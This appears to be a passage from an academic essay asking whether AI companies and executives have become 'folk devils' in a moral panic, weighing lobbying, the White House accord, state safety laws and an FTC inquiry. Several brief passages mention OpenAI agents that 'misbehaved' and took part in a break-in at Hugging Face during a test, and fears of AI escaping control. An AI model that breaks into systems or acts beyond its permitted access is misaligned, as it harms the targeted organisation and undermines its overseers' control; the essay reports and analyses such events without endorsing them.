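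In October 2017 someone calling themselves "Q" began posting on the message board 4chan, claiming to have access to government secrets. Q's followers, known as QAnon, came to believe that leading Democrats, film stars and financiers belonged to a ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers, and that Donald Trump was about to arrest them. One of the earliest posts said that Hillary Clinton would soon be arrested. She never was, and no evidence of the ring has ever appeared. In a 2021 poll by the Public Religion Research Institute, 15 per cent of Americans agreed that such a group controlled the country's government, media and finance.

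QAnon's targets were far more powerful than most of its followers, and the accusation was still false. The people accused during the British alarm over satanic ritual abuse in the early 1990s had no such power. Garland describes that alarm as apparently "entirely delusional", but people were still in prison because of it when he wrote in 2008. Clinton faced much the same charge, and no prosecutor took it up. Her power gave her some protection from the accusation but had no bearing on whether it was true.

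Other people were less well protected. In December 2016 a man who believed an earlier version of the story, known as "Pizzagate", walked into a Washington pizzeria with a rifle to rescue children he thought were held in the basement. He fired several shots, endangering the cooks and waiters rather than Clinton, and found that there was no basement. QAnon also borrows from old antisemitic legends about Jewish bankers and murdered children, so an attack supposedly on the elite can easily become an attack on a minority.

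Anyone who defends the anger at bankers has to point to the reckless lending and the bail-outs, because being wealthy is not evidence of wrongdoing. Likewise, anyone who defends anger at the heads of AI companies has to point to something they have done.

### Facts and definitions

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Scholars could find out how many people hated bankers, for how long, and whether the new laws owed more to that anger or to the cost of the rescue, but they often lack the evidence. David and colleagues complain that researchers on moral panics have too often studied newspapers and officials and neglected the audience. They call a newspaper's claim to have public opinion behind it "the purest ventriloquism". *The Sun*'s front page shows what its editors thought would sell, which may not be what its readers felt.

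Whether a moral panic can target an elite depends mostly on how the term is defined. Even if a survey proved that every adult in Britain loathed bankers in 2009, Critcher could say this wasn't a moral panic, because bankers aren't outsiders. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria don't mention the target's power, so someone using them could call the reaction to bankers a moral panic, but only after showing that it was excessive.

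Critcher's argument conflates a prediction with a definition. He predicts that bankers are too powerful for anyone to cast as villains, but the events of early 2009 are strong evidence against this, at least in the short term. He also defines moral panics as things that elites do to outsiders. He is entitled to that definition, which no event could disprove, but he can't use it to defend his prediction.

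The dispute about proportion is at least partly moral. Economists can estimate what the banks cost everyone else, but they can't calculate how angry a person who lost a job should have been with Fred Goodwin. Cohen thought that scholars of moral panic had to take sides because this kind of question requires a moral judgement.

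## Does the model survive a target that can fight back?

Four parts of Cohen's theory seem to need a weak target, though Critcher's definition of a moral panic doesn't show which parts would fail if the target were rich. A label has to stay attached to the target, nearly everyone has to accept it, the control culture has to act on it, and condemnation has to push the target further into the behaviour condemned. AI companies are a good test of each part because few private organisations are more powerful.

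### Can money remove a label?

A label sticks best when everything the target does seems to confirm it. David and colleagues describe this happening to asylum seekers in Britain. If they say they want to work, people see them as a threat to British workers, and if they obey the rule against working, people call them dependent on welfare. A powerful target should escape more easily, since it can pay for a reply or campaign against politicians who repeat the charge.

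AI companies have tried to fight back through lobbying and campaign money. In their disclosures to Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million, though it lobbies on much besides AI. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. The first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of the most capable models.

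One of the group's affiliates then ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use. Bores says he left because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. So a group funded by technology investors was using voters' dislike of a technology company against a politician who wanted to regulate the industry.

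The companies aren't all on the same side, either. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stricter rules for AI.

AI executives still carry the folk devil label despite heavy political spending. In the CNBC poll of August 2026, a year after Leading the Future began, at least 65 per cent of young Americans distrusted each of the nine executives. Distrust might have been even higher without the spending, and election advertisements are meant to win seats rather than improve executives' reputations.

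The companies' strength has more effect on how much the label harms them. An executive whom most young people distrust usually keeps his job and shares, whereas a novelist whom readers suspect of using AI can lose a book contract within weeks.

### Does a strong target prevent agreement?

Critcher summarises Goode and Ben-Yehuda's consensus criterion as requiring only a "minimal measure of consensus", which may exist within one segment of society. But the people who share it must agree about the culprit as well as the threat. A strong target should be able to prevent this agreement, because its allies will dispute the accusation.

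In 1964 magistrates, newspapers and MPs mostly condemned the Mods and Rockers in similar terms. In September 2026 Donald Trump invited AI executives to the White House, and Josh Hawley, a senator from Trump's own party, opened an investigation of OpenAI.

Americans agree more about the danger than about who is to blame. Most think AI is developing too fast. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The vote was a heavy defeat for the companies, but it doesn't measure public hostility, because some senators may have wanted only to protect their own states' powers. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reports that the sociologist Sheldon Ungar warned that researchers often substitute legislation or press coverage for evidence of what the public feels.

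There is no consensus that the companies are the wrongdoers, but we can't assume that their power is the reason. Many people know too little about the companies to tell them apart, and that obscurity can protect them from blame just as influence can.

### An accord, two laws and an investigation

We would expect officials who fear a powerful target to negotiate with it instead of punishing it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits this expectation closely. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

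The accord differs from the response at Margate, where no magistrate asked the Rockers to appoint an auditor. It could still help end public alarm, since Critcher lists an "apparent or symbolic resolution" among the reasons moral panics fade. A signing ceremony gives the impression that somebody has dealt with the problem. It is too soon to know whether this one has calmed the public.

State governments have gone further. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage such laws with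 an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, the day after the accord, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Unlike the accord, which the companies could have declined to sign, the inquiry is compulsory, though it is not a finding of guilt.

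Power therefore doesn't prevent control, though it can make the control milder. The New York legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act. Negotiations with the governor reduced the maximum to $1 million, the same as in California. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), and at that rate the company takes in $1 million roughly every 26 minutes. By comparison, the £75 fine at Margate in 1964 was nearly seven weeks' take-home pay for the average offender in Cohen's sample. The new laws' main effect will probably come from making companies disclose what they are doing.

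The laws are also weak evidence of a moral panic. California passed one on the second attempt, after a veto and an expert report, which looks more like ordinary lawmaking than a sudden outburst.

### Does condemnation make the companies worse?

Deviancy amplification depends on the target's weakness more than any other part of the model does. A teenager whom respectable people reject may have only other rejected teenagers for company, but AI executives still have investors, customers and presidents. They don't need to accept the identity their critics give them. There is no sign that any company has taken more risks because people called it reckless, and competition already gives the companies a reason to hurry. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved, the company paused some of its training, which is the opposite of what amplification predicts.

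However, a strong target, and only a strong one, can cause a different kind of spiral. Criticism of the companies leads politicians to propose rules, and the companies spend money to defeat those politicians in elections. Critics then cite the spending as proof that a few rich men are buying the government. Bores used Leading the Future's attacks on him in his appeals for donations. The Rockers, by contrast, had no money to spend on removing Harold Gurden from Parliament. It is unknown whether the companies' spending has made many voters more hostile.

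### Folk devils who answer back

Long before ChatGPT, sociologists began revising Cohen's model to account for targets who can answer their critics. McRobbie and Thornton (1995), in *Rethinking 'Moral Panic' for Multi-Mediated Social Worlds*, argue that the model is out of date because folk devils "can and do 'fight back'". Their best example is Sue Slipman of the National Council for One Parent Families, who defended single mothers against attacks by Conservative politicians in the early 1990s. She appeared in the media almost every week for several months. Journalists with tight deadlines and small budgets welcomed campaigners who could supply a good quotation at once and make a report look balanced.

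McRobbie and Thornton also describe the growth of smaller media. By the mid-1990s about 30 British magazines represented young people, gay readers had several papers of their own, and homeless people had *The Big Issue*. A panic could even backfire on the politicians who started it. When John Major, the prime minister, tried to build on the alarm over single mothers with a campaign called "Back to Basics", newspapers began investigating the sex lives of Conservative MPs.

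This revision fits the people who warn of catastrophe, who have newsletters, institutes and spokespeople. It also fits published authors, because the Authors Guild can speak for them when publishers suspect them of using AI. It fits a freelance writer much less well if the platform she works for won't answer her emails. McRobbie and Thornton concede that some people remain outside the new media, since publishers have little commercial interest in the very poor.

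McRobbie and Thornton describe weak groups that acquired a voice, but companies such as Google and Meta had press offices long before people worried about their AI. McRobbie and Thornton's argument explains why a panic has become harder to sustain, but not why the public would turn on somebody powerful in the first place.

One of their lesser-known examples is more helpful. In autumn 1993 the far-right British National Party won a council seat in east London. The Socialist Workers Party's newspaper told its readers that fascism was sweeping the country. Its chief folk devil was the police, whom it accused of betraying the working class by protecting the far right. The wider British public did not share this view, but the example shows that a powerful institution can be a folk devil for a small group of readers. Slačálek (2018), in *Morální panika a její kritici*, a Czech survey of the theory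 and its critics, likewise concludes that factions in a divided society can each mobilise their own moral panic.

"Tech oligarch" and "doomer" each seem to call up a familiar villain for one set of readers and mean little to most other people. A theory that allows for small panics can therefore count both as folk devils without a national consensus. But almost every political newsletter has a villain, so under such a theory, folk devils would be nearly everywhere.

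### A culture war over AI?

Garland thinks that societies may be moving from moral panics towards culture wars. He describes a moral panic as a vertical relationship, in which society looks down on a deviant group. A culture war is a more horizontal conflict between social groups, each of which tries to raise its own status and show that its way of life is better. The accused reject the deviant label, insist that their conduct is normal and valuable, and are as outraged as their accusers. Garland's examples include disputes over gay marriage and over Muslim girls who wear the hijab at school, which sometimes began as moral panics and became political contests.

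The quarrel between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down has several of these features. Each side has money and a political group that supports candidates. Each also sees itself as defending humanity. Andreessen accuses his opponents of something close to murder, and some of them accuse the industry of gambling with everyone's lives.

The dispute over AI in the arts fits even better. Illustrators who refuse to use AI are often making a claim about what a real artist is, and those who use it may feel looked down on. New rules for publishers wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about whose work deserves respect.

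The comparison with a culture war is weaker in other respects. American culture wars usually follow party lines, but opposition to data centres unites people on the left with listeners to Steve Bannon's programme. The two sides are also far from equal when residents of a small town face a company that can spend $40 billion. And the accused in a culture war normally insist that their conduct is harmless, while some of the best-known AI executives say theirs could end in catastrophe.

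Garland adds that participants now understand how panics work and use that knowledge. After the London shootings of 2007, Alan Duncan tried to make the problem seem as large as possible, while Tony Blair tried to make it seem small. The term "moral panic" is useful to anyone who, like Blair, wants to play down a problem. Garland describes it as a label that outsiders apply to people who are labelling others, and says it always carries some disparagement.

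Andreessen used the term "moral panic" to defend an industry in which he invests, although Cohen and his colleagues had used it to defend teenagers and drug-takers from the authorities. The theory can therefore protect powerful groups as well as the weaker ones it was written to defend.

### Blame that won't stay still

Ungar argues that alarms about modern risks, such as nuclear accidents, don't settle on a folk devil. Cavanagh (2007), in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, explains Ungar's idea of "roulette dynamics", in which people and institutions pass blame back and forth. The blame usually falls on the routine practices of a faceless organisation rather than on a wicked individual. In Ungar's account, ordinary people often start these alarms, and the accused are frequently powerful.

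This describes some AI disputes well. After the break-in at Hugging Face, people could blame the agents, the company that ran them, the design of the test or the absence of rules. A resident with a higher electricity bill can blame the data centre, the power company or the council. Beland argues that when a new collective threat appears, people often end up blaming elected officials. Voters did so in the town near St Louis where every incumbent on the council lost after approving a data centre. The councillors were the only people involved whom residents could vote out.

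However, Ungar separates blame from demonisation too sharply. Cavanagh tested this distinction on British newspaper coverage of fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000. The coverage had an obvious folk devil, the paedophile lurking in a chatroom, but he was often not the person newspapers held most responsible. In August 1996 *The Observer* singled out two men for their professional roles, one of them a director of an internet access provider. *The Daily Telegraph* called on governments to act. Cavanagh found that newspapers presented the paedophile almost as a force of nature, which made the people who had failed to stop him seem more culpable.

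Talk of "rogue" AI agents combines the two in the same way, treating the agent as the threat and blaming OpenAI for letting it out. Cavanagh reports that Hier also thinks risk and morality are becoming more entangled, so that an argument about safety easily becomes an argument about somebody's character.

Cavanagh also describes Ungar's claim that it makes little sense to call fear of a risk disproportionate, because nobody can yet check a harm that lies in the future. This is partly true of human extinction. But people can check some predictions as the years pass, and can check immediately whether a newspaper has misreported what a system did.

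### Folk devils without panics

Hayle thinks researchers have never properly defined the folk devil because they have treated it only as part of the moral panic. He proposes to study folk devils separately, as people whom others label evil. On this view, McRobbie and Thornton are wrong to treat "folk devil" as more or less another name for a marginal person, since most marginal people never get a reputation for evil.

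Hayle's evidence comes from five articles in the *Toronto Star*, which he chose because somebody in each used a word such as "evil" or "devil". In one, a detective said that a man accused of several murders was evil if the allegations were true. Hayle argues that there was no panic, because the paper had published eight articles about one of the victims, compared with five about each of several other people murdered in the city that year. In another article, Stephen Harper, then Canada's prime minister, linked the New Democratic Party to the devil. Hayle connects this joke to a pipeline dispute, but Harper had made it in a speech in 1997, long before the dispute. A third article, published almost fifty years after Hitler's death, mentioned in passing that he was evil.

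Most of these examples show only that people call each other evil. Cohen's folk devils are social types, and Slačálek notes that Cohen described their images as public property. One detective's opinion of one suspect doesn't fit that description, and neither does a single insult aimed at Sam Altman on X.

Hitler is a better example, because nearly everyone recognises him as a symbol of evil and nobody is panicking about him. So Hayle is right that a folk devil can exist without a panic. The reckless technology billionaire could likewise remain a stock film villain in years when few people were especially alarmed about AI.

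### Panics without folk devils

Hayle says the evidence clearly shows that a moral panic cannot happen without a folk devil, but he relies mainly on how Cohen, Goode and Ben-Yehuda, and others define a moral panic. Hier also reads Cohen as requiring a folk devil in every case, although Cohen's definition says that the threat may be a condition or an episode. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria rule out a panic without an enemy by definition, so no observation could count as an example of one.

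A more informative case is Ragnar Lundström's comparison of how British and Swedish newspapers reported benefit fraud, described by David and colleagues. British newspapers covered the subject steadily and concentrated on individual cheats, whom they depicted as lazy and dishonest. Swedish newspapers covered it in intense bursts but tended to avoid individual cases, writing instead about institutions, the cost to the state and the conditions that allowed people to cheat. The Swedish coverage was thus more volatile, as a moral panic should be, even though it had no personal villain.

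The newspaper coverage shows that intense concern about wrongdoing can occur without hostility to particular wrongdoers, though it can't prove by itself that Swedes were panicking or exaggerating the problem. Researchers can either drop the hostility criterion, as Critcher did for ecstasy and video nasties, or call the Swedish case something other than a moral panic.

Fear that AI will escape human control could take the Swedish form. People might become very alarmed, even far more than the danger warrants, and blame competition between companies, weak laws and the pressure to keep up with China without deciding that anyone in particular was wicked.

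### What the villain can't tell us

Whether a fear has a folk devil doesn't settle whether it is justified. Fear of AI could lack one, and so not be a moral panic, and still be mistaken. In May 1910 the Earth was due to pass through the tail of Halley's Comet, which astronomers had found to contain a poisonous gas. Some people sealed their windows or bought "comet pills". Their fear had no folk devil, but the gas was far too thin to hurt anyone.

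If AI executives or doomers have become folk devils, that doesn't show that the fear is unfounded either. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about moral panics and set out to show that people exaggerated the amount of child pornography on the internet. Paedophiles were already among the most hated figures in Britain and the United States, yet Jenkins found that there was a substantial amount of such material online and that the public had neglected the problem.

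Both arguments fail because people choose whom to blame for reasons that often have little to do with the size of the danger. A culprit may be easy to picture, unable to reply or already disliked. Feelings about a culprit can also distort judgement, since people may believe or dismiss every criticism of Meta's models depending on whether they loathe or admire Mark Zuckerberg. This is a good reason to check the evidence for a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

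Researchers' willingness to use the term "moral panic" is no better a guide. Garland points out that several experts on moral panics, including Goode, refused to apply it to the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, although they thought the reaction fitted the model in most respects. He suspects they were mainly being tactful because so many people had died. Some later writers did call it a moral panic.

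The chance that an AI system will escape human control depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do and how well people can contain it. A sudden change in public opinion of Sam Altman, for better or worse, would not immediately make OpenAI's agents easier or harder to contain.
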